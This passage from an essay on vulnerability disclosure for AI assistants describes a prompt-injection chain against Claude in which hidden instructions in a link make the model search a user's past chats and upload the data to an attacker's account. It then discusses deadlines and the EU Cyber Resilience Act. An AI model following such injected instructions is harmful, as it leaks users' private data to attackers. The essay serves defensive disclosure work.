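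It often would. Anthropic and AWS each fixed a flaw in a coding agent within two weeks, while Microsoft took 135 days to patch Reprompt. All three companies had a specific attack route to close, so the lack of a complete cure for prompt injection doesn't explain Microsoft's slower fix.

A set of findings published in March 2026 shows why the answer can differ even within a single report. The security firm Oasis combined three weaknesses in Claude into an attack it called Cloudy Day, which TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* describes:

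- **Hidden instructions.** A link could open a new chat with a question already filled in, along with instructions that the user couldn't see. Claude read both when the user pressed Enter.
- **A way out for the data.** Claude's sandbox couldn't connect to outside servers, but it could reach Anthropic's own. The instructions could make Claude search the user's earlier conversations for sensitive information and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account.
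- **A misleading address.** A genuine Claude web address could forward visitors to any other site, so an attacker could place a Google ad that appeared to lead to Claude.

When TechRadar reported the attack, Anthropic had fixed the first weakness, the prompt injection, and was working on the other two. Anthropic could fix the prompt injection by stopping links from carrying invisible text, which did not require making Claude any better at recognising an attacker's instructions.

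The misleading address is an ordinary web flaw, and 30 days should be plenty of time to restrict where it can send people. The upload route probably needs more thought, since some customers may have good reasons to let code in the sandbox use Anthropic's servers. It is also the most important of the three to close, because an attacker who can no longer hide instructions in a link might put them in a document instead and use the same route to get the data out. Rehberger had already reported a similar way to make Claude upload files to an attacker.

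A finder should therefore set a deadline for each weakness, so that the first fix doesn't give false assurance, as OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak did.

### What a deadline can do for a weakness without a fix

Even after Anthropic has fixed all three, Claude may still follow instructions in something it reads, and setting a deadline cannot produce a patch that prevents this. The general problem is already public, so only the specific wording of a successful attack is still secret.

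The most sensible approach is to publish the attack route at the deadline but withhold the wording of the prompt, as Rehberger did with Windsurf. The finder can then tell users what an attacker could reach, what the vendor has changed and how to limit the damage. The deadline also gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

Part of Project Zero's new policy suits prompt injection well. Project Zero will still check whether bugs are fixed, but the result no longer affects the publication date, so it can explain how users are protected without making what Silvanovich calls "a binary judgement". That would help with an injection that used to work half the time and now works once in a hundred attempts. However, Project Zero normally publishes technical details, which for a prompt injection could include text that still sometimes works.

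Of the two main arguments for shorter deadlines, one also applies more strongly to AI assistants than the other. Rediscovery is a serious concern, since at least two other researchers had found the Copilot approval flaw that Rehberger reported. But attackers can't compare the old and new versions of an assistant that runs only on the vendor's servers, so they learn less from its patch. As with EchoLeak, customers have nothing to install, so the finder can usually publish as soon as the vendor has blocked the attack route, unless similar products still have the same flaw. Coding agents that people install on their own computers are more like ordinary software, and some users will need time to update.

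### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

A finder's deadline has no legal force, but the European Union has set some that do. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send these reports to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

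| Report | Due |
|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The authorities don't automatically publish what they receive, so these duties supplement public disclosure but don't replace it.

The Act has no general exemption for AI, so it applies to a coding agent installed on a programmer's computer as it does to any other software. It also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and a product needs for one of its functions, which probably includes the servers behind an assistant's phone app. It probably doesn't cover an assistant available only through a website. A manufacturer might therefore have to report the same prompt injection for one version of a product but not for another.

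The definition of a vulnerability covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, whether or not a patch exists, so it includes prompt injection. But the duty to report begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so a researcher's good-faith demonstration isn't enough. EchoLeak would not have triggered the duty, because Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use. Finding C, the theft of a user's mail, would trigger it if a criminal carried out the attack and the manufacturer found out. A manufacturer that keeps poor records of what its agent reads and sends may never have the evidence that triggers the duty.

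Broader duties follow on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, which more than a third of the vendors in Piao's study lacked. Once they release a security update, they will also have to publish information about the vulnerability it fixes, although they can delay this while users install the update. For products within the Act's scope, this requirement should make it harder to fix a flaw like the one in Claude Code Security Review without publishing an advisory. It may have less effect on a flaw that the vendor calls an architectural limitation, because the vendor may never release a fix, and the requirement applies only after one is released.
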